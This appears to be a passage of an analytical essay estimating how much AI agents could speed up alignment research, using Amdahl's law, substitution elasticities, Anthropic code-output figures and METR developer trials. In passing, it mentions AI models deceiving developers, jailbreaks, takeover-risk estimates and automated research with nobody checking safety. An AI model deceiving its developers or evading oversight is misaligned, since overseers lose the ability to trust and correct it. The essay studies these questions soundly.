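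A forum debate about AI development produced an example with a larger speedup. Researchers split their time equally between two lines of research that are about equally good and serve the same purpose. AI makes the first line 30 times faster but doesn't help with the second. If the researchers keep splitting their work equally, the overall speedup is 1.9. If they all move to the first line, it could be more than 10, depending on how quickly the returns diminish. The software engineer who posts as snewman and wrote the criticism of *AI 2027* based on Amdahl's law conceded that this would have some impact.

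A step can take up half of a project for either of two reasons. Each unit of progress may require that much of it, which would make the step a bottleneck. Or researchers may have done that much because it was sensible at the old speeds, and could get by with less. A time-use survey would record the same human share in both cases.

### A formula for substitution

How much people gain by changing the mix depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which a standard economic model treats as a constant. If researchers divide their time as well as they can, both before and after they get AI, the speedup is

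S = [(1 − h)s^(σ−1) + h]^(1/(σ−1))

S now measures how much sooner they produce research of the same value, which may involve a different mix of steps.

At σ = 0, extra execution cannot replace any judgment, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, 1/(h + (1 − h)/s). As σ approaches 1, the speedup approaches s^(1−h), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. For any σ below 1, the speedup cannot exceed h^(−1/(1−σ)), however fast execution becomes. When σ is 1 or more, the speedup grows without limit as execution gets faster.

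The 11% gain for the literature search rises to 21% at σ = 0.5 and to 58% at σ = 1. In the example with two lines of research, a more than tenfold speedup requires a σ of about 1.5.

The next table applies the formula to the flattery project with execution ten times faster. The last column measures execution in the hours it would have taken without AI.

| σ | Speedup | Hours of judgment | Hours of execution with AI | Execution in pre-AI hours |
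|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 300 | 70 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 156 | 115 | 1,150 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 60 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 6 | 131 | 1,310 |

The hours make it easier to judge which values of σ are believable. At σ = 0.5, the researchers think for about half as long, run 65% more experiments and get an equally good result, which seems possible. At σ = 2, they would have six hours to settle what counts as flattery, interpret all the results and decide whether the method works. It is hard to see how less than twice the original amount of experimentation could make up for the other 294 hours.

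Small changes in σ have a large effect on the ceiling. With a human share of 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 and about 10 at σ = 0.7. But ceilings can be misleading here, because research may approach them very slowly. The flattery project has a ceiling of 11 at σ = 0.5, which seems to leave room for a tenfold speedup, yet execution would have to become almost 2,000 times faster to get there. This table shows how many times faster execution has to be for a tenfold speedup of each of the three invented projects:

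| σ | Experiment-heavy (h = 0.1) | Flattery (h = 0.3) | Theory-heavy (h = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Instant | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 17 | 1,860 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 15 | 64 | Impossible |
| 1 | 13 | 27 | 2,150 |
| 2 | 11 | 14 | 31 |

The value of σ matters most for the flattery project, which could not reach a tenfold speedup at σ = 0.5 but conceivably could at σ = 1. The theory-heavy project would need a σ well above 1 for the same speedup, meaning that more reading, routine derivations and drafting would have to substitute well for deciding which definitions matter.

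All these figures leave out the time spent checking, and researchers who make up for less judgment with more execution have more to check. Suppose they spend 60 hours on instructing and checking for every 700 hours' worth of execution, as in the earlier example. Work that took an hour by hand now takes 6 minutes to execute and about 5 minutes of human attention, so the effective speedup of execution is 5.4 times rather than ten. The overall speedup falls from 3.7 to 2.8 at σ = 0.5 and from 5.0 to 3.3 at σ = 1. Even instant execution would effectively be only 11.7 times faster, which isn't enough for a tenfold speedup of the flattery project at any σ in the table. Checking therefore limits the speedup even where substitution had removed the limit, unless researchers can check a smaller fraction of the work as the amount grows.

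### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Nobody seems to have measured σ for alignment research. The nearest substitute is an inference from code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used that figure to estimate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become. He calls this researcher uplift, and it is the same as Greenblatt's serial labour acceleration.

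He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median answer among people he asked, and that AI speeds up nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

What makes the estimate interesting is that it barely changes with σ. The eightfold figure is the amount of code people produced, and that depends both on how much faster they code and on how much of their time they choose to spend coding. With M for the increase in output and s for the speedup of coding alone, the relationship is

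M = s^σ / S^(σ−1)

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with fast coding tools will spend less time coding and more on whatever holds them up. Output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough. Kwa's figures show how the two effects offset each other:

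| σ | Implied speedup of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

They offset each other this well partly by luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M = e², or about 7.4. Anthropic's code output grew eightfold, which is close to that. If it had grown thirtyfold, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2. The method will therefore become less informative if code output keeps growing.

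The eightfold increase is also evidence about σ. If σ were 0 and half the work were not sped up, research could go at most twice as fast, so researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending only 3.5% of their time on coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He thinks it reasonable to believe that they spend more than 17% of their time coding and that AI has made coding less than 23 times faster, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. Anthropic could check this by measuring how its researchers divide their time.

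If σ were also between 0.5 and 1 for the flattery project, ten times faster execution with no checking would speed up the project by a factor of 3.7 to 5.0. This is well above the 2.7 given by Amdahl's law but still far from 10.

### Is it really eight times as much code?

The inference depends on a line of code in 2026 being worth as much as a line in 2024. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, so Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If half of coding time used to go to low-stakes code, AI would have to speed up low-stakes code 22.6 times and high-stakes code 2.8 times to explain the eightfold output, and the uplift would be 2.5. He gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 when low-stakes code took anywhere from 90% to 30% of coding time, though the results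 depend more on how far the two kinds of code can replace each other than on this share.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. With a central figure of 1.83, which Kwa himself calls sketchy, the real increase at Anthropic would be 4.4-fold and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that AI inflates line counts by much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, when output per person had reached 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 5.8 and then 8 times can't come mainly from a switch to wordier code.

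His other two worries are about what people choose to do with code that AI makes quick to write. His colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never write by hand, such as a chart of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and one person redid a project's entire statistical method as a sanity check. If people allocate their time sensibly, something that would take an hour by hand but takes 2.4 minutes with AI must be worth at least 2.4 minutes of their usual coding, or they wouldn't make it. But coding with AI is fun, and some people may be doing more of it than their research needs.

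Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. He considers his estimate consistent with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's overall rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

He says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. One colleague, Nate Rush, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks a single metric can't support so much confidence. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and "the argument falls apart".

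Rush's figure would weaken both of Kwa's conclusions. With 2.5 times as much real code, the uplift is about 1.6 at σ = 1. The lower limit on σ also drops, because researchers who spend 17% of their time coding could produce that much code with coding 7 times faster and a σ of only 0.2. An eightfold increase in code is evidence that code can replace other work only if people really had a use for the extra code.

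A more basic difficulty for alignment research is that Kwa's σ measures how easily code can substitute for everything else researchers do, including writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. Much of that other work is also execution. A script that replaces two days of sorting data by hand, for example, leaves the amount of judgment unchanged. The σ between execution and judgment could therefore be lower than 0.5 even if Kwa is right about code.

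### Where a wide search can replace insight

Even snewman, who doubted that fast agents would help much if they chose their experiments badly, allows that people can sometimes use speed to improve quality by generating and testing many candidates, as long as they have a good way to identify the best one.

A simple calculation shows how much that condition matters. Suppose AI proposes fixes for a problem and their quality follows a bell curve. With a perfect test, the best of 10 proposals is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Each tenfold increase in search adds less than the one before. If people instead choose by a score that has a correlation of only 0.3 with quality, the top scorer among 1,000 proposals is on average about 1.0 standard deviations better than typical. A perfect test would achieve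 the same with only four proposals. When the score is poor, improving it helps more than almost any amount of extra search.

Some alignment problems can already be measured well enough for trial and error to work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks can measure deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A person who understood exactly why a model flatters people might find a fix after one or two attempts. The AI agents in the paper could do without that understanding because they could try many fixes and keep whatever improved the scores while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

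Braun's toy models were a similar case. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, he explains that his sweeps had to cover every combination of settings, because more efficient search methods look only for the best one. A commenter thought that cleverer methods could in principle also reveal how the settings interact. This disagreement matters less when experiments are easy to run, since a team with plenty of computing power can run the full grid even if it is inefficient, though people still have to look at the output.

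Search often shifts judgment in this way, from choosing experiments to reading their results. Suppose the flattery researchers could spend 12 hours choosing the three most informative of 20 experiments, then an hour reading each result, for a total of 15 hours. If they run all 20 instead, they skip the choosing but spend 20 hours reading, five hours more in total. Running all 20 saves time only if they average less than 45 minutes per result or use a metric to discard most of them.

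One forum proposal would search widely for projects by having AI collect the experiment ideas people have posted on a research forum and carry out every one that looks doable. Good researchers usually prefer to pursue their own ideas over other people's, so there may be some easy finds. The proposal describes taste as a major obstacle. Someone else in the thread thought that alignment needs a lot of conceptual progress before current AI can help with implementation, and that easier experiments wouldn't make much difference until then.

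In a dispute in the comments on snewman's *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, around the start of 2025, a commenter called Thane argued that techniques that work on small models often fail on large ones, and that two good techniques may not work together. Searching with ten times as many small experiments would therefore not produce ten times as much progress. On this view, the scarce skill is picking the technique to try at full scale. Thane expected AI without human-level generality to double the productivity of AI researchers at most, and argued that if ordinary engineering were holding companies back, they would already have hired more engineers.

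Another commenter answered that most of the labour in AI research is engineering, and that companies seem to care about hiring fast, capable engineers about as much as hiring scientists. No company can hire people who work around the clock at ten times normal speed for almost nothing. Such engineers could make large experiments cheaper and easier to run, as well as running more small ones. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is slightly above Thane's limit, but Rush's corrections would lower it to below that limit. Either way, the evidence so far doesn't support the tenfold gain that the commenter thought possible.

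### Steps that need a fixed amount of judgment

More experiments can't settle what counts as flattery. If the researchers have the wrong definition, more tests will measure the wrong thing more precisely. People also still have to decide whether the results justify releasing the model, however many tests they run.

Even a few steps like these can restore most of Amdahl's limit. Suppose the flattery researchers can trade the 100 hours they spend on evaluating the work and deciding what to do next for more execution, at σ = 1, but the 200 hours they spend on framing the question and interpreting the results have no substitute. With execution ten times faster, the 800 hours of execution, evaluation and deciding what to do next shrink to 107. The whole project then takes 307 hours, a speedup of 3.3, compared with 5.0 if σ were 1 throughout. However fast execution becomes, the other 200 hours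 remain, so the project can never be more than five times faster. A single σ for a whole project therefore hides whether some judgment has no substitute, which is what matters most.

Empirical projects may contain more of this judgment than they appear to. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary experimental alignment research depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter expected that in some of Carlsmith's examples of good empirical research, the researchers were probably not measuring what they thought they were, and that only conceptual work could reveal which examples these were. If so, running more of the same experiments would not expose the mistake. Carlsmith wants to automate easily evaluated research first, but if the commenter is right, there is less of it than there seems to be.

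Execution and judgment can also depend on each other in a way the formula leaves out. snewman suggests that experts who no longer do any routine work may lose the information their best judgments are based on. A researcher who reads hundreds of transcripts while debugging a test may notice that the model is flattering people in a way her definition doesn't cover. If an agent does the debugging, she saves hours but may never notice the problem, and her later decisions may be slower or worse.

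### Could AI without ideas make safety research five to ten times faster?

A participant in a forum exchange about handing research over to AI gave a much more optimistic estimate. They wrote that AI systems that could do machine-learning tasks about a week long on their own, but relied on people for interesting ideas, could plausibly speed up safety work by a factor of 5 to 10 if they were cheap and fast enough.

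The participant gave no calculation. For experiment-heavy work, the claim holds without any substitution, because Amdahl's law already gives a speedup of 7.7 with a human share of 0.1 and execution 30 times faster. For work like the flattery project, the same execution speedup gives 3.1, and reaching 5 to 10 would require a σ between about 0.4 and 0.9, not counting time for checking. At a human share of 0.7, even a σ of 1 would give only 2.8.

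So the claim is mainly about which kind of research alignment needs, and the two sides went on to argue about that. A sceptic accepted the figure for some kinds of safety work but thought that "real alignment" requires people to gain a deep understanding of intelligence and agency. The sceptic estimated that for a speedup of 5 to 10 times, more than 90% of the path to that understanding would have to consist of week-long machine-learning tasks. The share was this high because people often need to know the details of how an experiment was run to learn anything from it, and because they would lose more time to the AI's mistakes.

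The optimist doubted that such an understanding was necessary. The optimist thought that a lot of fairly ordinary machine-learning research could make AI much less likely to deceive its developers, and that most of it will be easier once powerful AI exists to experiment on. The optimist guessed that a huge amount of this research, done very well, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The sceptic thought the reduction couldn't be that large, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

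Neither side had data, and the sceptic admitted that both were guessing. The optimist conceded that this work is not easy to verify or scale up, and gave that as the reason for not simply paying the existing machine-learning community to do it. The work may be just as hard to verify when AI does it. The tenfold end of the range therefore depends on checking becoming easier as well as execution becoming faster.

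### Adding or multiplying human and AI research

People who expect AI to do most alignment research soon often conclude that work done today matters little. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, traces this conclusion to the assumption that human and AI research add together, and that alignment is solved once the total is large enough. On that assumption, if people contribute 1 unit and AI contributes 9, doubling the human contribution raises the total by only 10%.

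The post's alternative is to multiply human understanding by the AI's work. People come to manage AI researchers, and the better they understand the subject, the more they can get out of the AI. Doubling human understanding then doubles the total output, however much the AI does. What people learn about alignment now would be worth perhaps ten times as much later, when they have many AI researchers to direct.

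Adding corresponds to an infinite σ, where AI work can perfectly replace human work. Multiplying resembles the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), where both kinds of work matter but faster AI always helps. The post also describes people's ability to supervise and judge AI output as the main bottleneck, and a real bottleneck implies a σ below 1. Past a certain point, more AI output would then add almost nothing, and only better or faster human judgment would help. That makes the case for building up human expertise even stronger than it is under the post's own assumption.

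One respondent accepted that supervision could be a bottleneck but disagreed on how to fix it. They argued that someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem should work on ways of overseeing AI in general rather than become an expert on the problem. In their view, the lack of an expert supervisor won't hold research back for long, while the lack of good oversight could prevent a company from using its most capable models at all. They added that better oversight would help with every problem at once. The post's author objected that nobody has a scientific way to estimate how likely a given model is to cause a catastrophe, and that finding one would take the kind of fundamental research the respondent wanted to postpone.

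Another reader described current AI as a multiplier of competence and warned that competence can be negative. This reader could get useful answers only to questions they could almost answer already, because the AI usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one, and they had to be able to spot the wrong ones quickly. A hundred more answers would help such a reader only if they already knew enough to reject most of them.

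## Parallel projects, experiment time and institutions

The calculations so far assume that a researcher has only one project and sits idle while AI executes it. In practice she can start a second project while she waits. She then gets more research done in a year, but she doesn't finish the first project any sooner.

### Output and elapsed time

Suppose one researcher does the flattery project alone, working 40 hours a week. Without AI, the 1,000 hours take her 25 weeks. If agents do the 700 hours of execution, each project needs only 300 hours of her time. As long as she always has another project to work on while the agents run, she finishes 3.3 times as many projects as before.

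That is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, 1/h, and she can reach it even with slow agents:

| Speed of execution | Speedup of one project if she waits | Output if she fills every wait | Projects under way at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 times faster | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 times faster | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Instant | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |

Agents that work no faster than she does would already more than triple her output. Faster agents shorten each project but don't increase the number she can finish. Running more projects in parallel can't raise her output beyond 3.3 times either, because each one needs another 300 hours of her judgment.

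Switching between projects also takes time, since she has to remember what each experiment was for and which explanations she has already ruled out. If that takes half an hour and she returns to each project 40 times, she loses 20 hours per project and her output falls from 3.3 to 3.1 times the old level. If she also spends 60 hours per project instructing and checking the agents, it falls to 2.6.

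Working on several projects at once is less worthwhile as agents get faster. When execution is twice as fast, the waits add up to 350 hours per project, so a researcher gains from filling them even if switching takes a lot of time. When execution is ten times as fast, the waits add up to only 70 hours, and if switching takes longer than that, she would do better to wait.

### Gustafson's law

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more powerful machines usually run bigger problems instead of running the same problem faster. Amdahl's law holds the problem fixed and shows how much the time falls. Gustafson held the time fixed and calculated how much more work gets done:

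scaled speedup = h + (1 − h)s

With h = 0.3 and execution ten times faster, the result is 7.3. The flattery researchers would still spend 1,000 hours on the project, including 300 on judgment, but in the other 700 hours AI would do work that used to take 7,000 hours. The result grows without limit as execution gets faster.

Gustafson's law fits a weather simulation well, since a finer grid adds calculations without adding much to the set-up. It fits research when a bigger experiment takes no more thought than a small one, such as when researchers run the same test on 100 chatbots instead of 10. It doesn't fit adding a second project, which has its own question to frame and results to interpret.

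The figure of 7.3 also measures the amount of work done rather than its value. Like Greenblatt's current work acceleration, it overstates the benefit unless the extra 6,300 hours' worth of execution is worth the time it would have taken by hand. The researchers also still wait 1,000 hours for their answer.

### Research that has to happen in order

Higher output may be enough if alignment consists of many separate problems. Anthropic describes fixing known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as a slow loop in which researchers propose a method, run the experiment, and check that the fix carries over to new situations without damaging the model's general abilities. Researcher time still limits the pace, but different people can work on different failures at once.

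By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, thinks the most important work is largely serial, meaning that each insight depends on earlier ones and adding people can't speed it up much. He illustrates this with a simplified model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. The whole job therefore takes at least 25 years however many people join, and Soares considers even that fairly fast.

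His reasons come from the history of science. He doubts anyone could have reached something like general relativity without spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He also argues that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, and that finding better ones can take a new generation, trained in the old ideas but less attached to them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, a rush of talented people in the last five years won't be enough.

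Soares adds that leading alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many of them would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, people with a strong vision of their own start a new line of research instead of speeding up someone else's, and his attempts to get several of them to work in the same direction failed. If each line takes 30 years to succeed, starting ten more would not bring success sooner.

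He concedes that real lines of research differ in length, which makes extra researchers more valuable than his example suggests. If a line takes anywhere from 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely, one researcher needs 30 years on average. The first of four researchers to succeed needs 18 years on average, and the first of nine needs 14. Nine times as many researchers therefore make the field about twice as fast, if everyone can recognize the successful line when it succeeds.

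A bigger objection is that alignment may not need a new theory. Even Soares thinks many people can share the work of observing how existing models behave. He can imagine a large number of researchers coming to understand an AI's thinking this way with good enough tools, though he doubts they will get those tools in time. Carlsmith's view that a lot of alignment research resembles normal science also suggests that people can divide up much of the work.

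One reader asked Soares whether anyone had tried to estimate what fraction of the total hours is serial. Soares's argument depends on that number, but the only figure he gives is an invented one. Another reader supported him, saying that difficult new fields usually take 30 to 40 years to mature and that they couldn't think of one that anybody had managed to speed up. But those fields had no AI that could do research, so they are weak evidence about what such AI could change.

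If Soares is right, the value of AI depends on how much it shortens each step in the chain. The theory-heavy project includes 700 hours of judgment, so AI can make it at most 1.4 times faster while people judge at their old pace. A 25-year chain of such projects would still take more than 17 years. AI that thought 30 times faster than people, and at least as well, could in principle finish the chain in ten months, but it would have to make the judgments itself. Soares's argument is therefore a stronger objection to human-directed assistance than to automated alignment research.

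### More people or more agents

Agents' work may combine better than that of Soares's visionaries, because an agent without an agenda of its own can follow the researcher's. Soares guesses that support staff and a few like-minded colleagues could make one leading researcher about twice as fast. Agents play roughly the same role in human-directed assistance, so his guess is also a rough forecast of the speedup from agents. A speedup limit of 2 would correspond to a human share of 0.5. Agents could be faster and more numerous than human support staff, but the leading researcher would still have to come up with the ideas.

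Having ten times as many researchers generally speeds up research less than having researchers who think ten times faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models this for AI development with a fixed amount of computing power. In its model, 30 times as many researchers make AI software improve 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times faster make it improve 5.5 times faster. The difference comes from what economists call "stepping on toes", where people working in parallel duplicate or get in the way of each other's work. On the same assumptions, making AI software improve ten times faster takes either researchers who think 100 times faster or more than 2,000 times as many researchers.

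This may affect AI less than it affects people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Greenblatt suggests that copies of an AI could split up a task that people can't, because each copy can start with everything the original knew about it. He guesses that better coordination would give another factor of 2 in speed. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that copies also tend to make the same mistakes.

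If AI does nearly all well-specified execution, as Africa expected, a lab gains little by hiring people to write and run experiments. A second person who can frame questions and interpret results doubles the number of projects the lab can direct, but neither person's projects finish sooner.

### Experiments that take days

If the 25-week flattery project became ten times faster, it would take about 18 days. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run, so long runs that used to be a small part of the project could take up most of it. The table shows how many runs fit into each period if they run back to back, with no time between them to look at the results.

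| Length of one run | 25 weeks (no speedup) | 7.5 weeks (3.3 times faster) | 2.5 weeks (10 times faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1,400 | 420 | 140 |
| 1 day | 175 | 52 | 17 |
| 3 days | 58 | 17 | 5 |
| 1 week | 25 | 7 | 2 |

Runs of a little over three hours, like those Braun's team had after moving to real models, would still fit easily. Five three-day runs in a row would take up 15 of the 18 days, although 15 days is less than a tenth of the original 25 weeks. If nothing else could happen during the runs, all the other work would have to become 64 times faster. A sixth run would rule out a tenfold speedup.

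At a speedup of 3.3, the same five runs take 15 of the project's 52 days, and the researchers have plenty of thinking to do while they wait. Long experiments are therefore mainly a problem for plans that need a much larger speedup than human-directed assistance can deliver on a project like this.

Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by running several variants at once, using more chips per run or testing on smaller models. But an experiment designed in response to the last result has to wait for that result, and a fix that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

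Evaluation may also slow down as AI improves. A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, the forecast that scored ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up, pointed out that once an AI can do week-long tasks, the obvious way to test it takes a very long time. Researchers then have to speed up the test or find a less demanding substitute. The commenter expected this to hold back capabilities research more than alignment research, because many areas of alignment could still use tasks that take minutes or hours.

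### Labour and computing power

Experiments also compete for chips. Greenblatt's rule for AI development, progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is computing power, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table holds computing power fixed and shows, for different labour exponents, how much labour would have to accelerate for tenfold progress and how much progress would result from the flattery project's ceiling of 3.3.

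| Labour exponent | Labour acceleration needed for tenfold progress | Progress if labour is 3.3 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 2,150 | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 66 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |

The first three rows cover Greenblatt's plausible range. The figures of 66 and 2,150 are larger than the increases for which he trusts the rule, so they show that a tenfold gain would take a very large increase but aren't good estimates of its size. In principle, more chips could make up the difference, but with labour 3.3 times faster and an exponent of 0.55, tenfold progress would take about 38 times as much computing power, which is also outside the rule's range.

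Experts disagree about the exponent even for AI development. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that labour would have to accelerate about 5.3-fold to double the overall rate of AI progress. He attributes a third of that progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. He believes the AI Futures Project's model implies that doubling would take about an eightfold acceleration. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be fortyfold if the observed uplift was really fourfold. If the rest of Greenblatt's model is right, the eightfold and fortyfold figures imply labour exponents of about 0.44 and 0.25. He suspects, however, that Anthropic's survey mostly captured impressions and didn't measure serial labour acceleration.

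Alignment research probably depends less on computing power, which would put it lower in the table. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* scores research areas by how much labour limits their progress, with 10 meaning that only labour does. The five safety areas average 8.1 and the five capabilities areas 4.5. Even the lowest safety score, 6.75 for scalable oversight, is slightly above the highest capabilities score, 6.62 for building the software that lets models act as agents. These scores are rough guesses, but theoretical work clearly needs little computing power.

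The advantage may not last. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* notes that Anthropic has claimed it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If so, alignment experiments will need more computing power as models grow.

Nobody seems to have measured either exponent for alignment research. Greenblatt has suggested ways to measure them for AI development. A large company such as Google could look for teams that got more or less computing power than planned and see how their progress changed, or it could deliberately give some researchers much less than others. A company could run the same comparison on its safety teams. The results would apply only to roughly today's balance of people and chips. Greenblatt also warns that researchers who suddenly lose computing power may need time to learn to work without it.

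### Research without people in the loop

Forecasts of fully automated AI development show what might happen if humans did none of the work. Davidson and Houlden consider AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much labour. They assume that computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand it or make sure it is safe.

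Even so, they expect AI software to improve at first only 2 to 32 times faster than it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Their distribution implies about a 42% chance that the initial speedup is at least tenfold.

Most of their evidence suggests a somewhat larger speedup than their median estimate. Five AI researchers' estimates of the total effect imply a tenfold speedup of software progress, while their estimates of the separate sources of the gain imply a 28-fold speedup. Davidson and Houlden's own economic model gives 15-fold. They chose a lower median because weaker AI would probably have made the easiest improvements already. Progress could also accelerate after the initial jump as AI improves itself, and they put the chance of fitting more than ten years of AI progress into one year at about 20%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith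 in the specific numbers.

Greenblatt is more optimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that an automated company might have the equivalent of a million top researchers, or 20,000 working at 50 times human speed. He gets the 50 by multiplying several guesses and rounding down:

- a factor of 5 because AI works faster at any given moment
- a factor of 3 because it never stops
- a factor of 2 because it can pass simple subtasks to weaker but faster models
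- a factor of 2 because copies coordinate better than people

His model then implies that algorithms would improve about 50 times faster than they do now. He thinks that is probably too high, so his median guess for the initial speedup is about 20 times, or a bit less. He calls all of this "wild speculation".

People who direct research can't have most of these advantages. They need sleep, and they can't give an assistant a half-formed idea along with all its context. If Davidson and Houlden are right, though, removing people from AI development could easily produce less than a tenfold speedup, because limited computing power would still slow it down. The speedup for automated alignment research might be larger if it needs fewer chips, or smaller because its results are harder to check and the forecast allows no time for people to check them.

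### Institutions

A company with capable AI and plenty of chips can still be slow to use them. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes what it calls the "big" claim for automated alignment research. According to this claim, AI capability limits alignment research, so the research will become more productive as AI becomes more dangerous. The forecast of a critical period of 6 to 12 months depends on this claim. The paper argues that useful progress requires institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are the main obstacle.

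How much such barriers limit the speedup depends on whether organizations can remove them in advance. A two-week wait for approval takes up 8% of a 25-week project. If the project shrinks to 2.5 weeks and the wait stays the same, only three and a half days remain for the research. The 17 weeks of peer review that Hebenstreit and colleagues mention would last almost seven times as long as the project. But a company can approve a type of experiment once instead of each time, and it can use its own results before peer review. Organizations can also build capacity ahead of time, so the paper's argument is a better reason to start early than to expect a permanent limit on speed.

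*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* proposes several preparations of this kind. A company could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before anyone applies it to capabilities research, and could promise them a fixed share of its computing power. Research groups could build pipelines that new models can slot into, write detailed proposals, and publish notes on failed experiments for AI to learn from. They could also reorganize teams around many AI agents. Outside researchers can do much of this without anyone's permission. Early access and computing power are harder to get, because a company has to give up something it could use to compete. Some of the tools would also speed up capabilities research.

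Other industries may solve part of the problem. Carlsmith points out that difficulty in evaluating AI's work will hinder many profitable uses, so companies will work hard to overcome it. He worries that the solutions may arrive after rapid AI development has used up too much of the time that alignment research needed.

A safety board can agree in advance which tests a model has to pass, but not what to do about a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. If the board meets once a month, researchers wait about two weeks on average for its answer, nearly as long as a project sped up tenfold would take. The company could remove most of that wait by calling a meeting whenever a result is ready. The board would still need time to understand the result and decide, but that time already counts towards h as judgment.

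## What has been measured so far

The most direct way to measure a speedup is to time people on similar work with and without AI. METR did this with programmers in early 2025, and the tools of the time made them slower. Later evidence mostly points to a speedup, but much of it is people's own estimates.

### Timing programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs, that averaged two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it, so having AI could not influence which tasks they chose. When they used AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude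 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, a speedup factor of 0.84. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved 20%, a speedup factor of 1.25. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including that the developers already knew their projects very well, that the projects were large and complex, and that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the result, and think AI could have sped up work on small new projects considerably even then. The models have also improved a great deal since. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because most later figures rely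 on people's own judgment.

The trial also gives a rough value for part of the checking time c. Screen recordings of 74 tasks show that developers with AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Since tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, that is about 11% of the time they would have taken without it. At the same rate, the flattery researchers would spend 75 hours checking their 700 hours of execution, a little more than the 60 assumed so far. This excludes the time they would need to write instructions.

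### Why the second trial was hard to run

METR began another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
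| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

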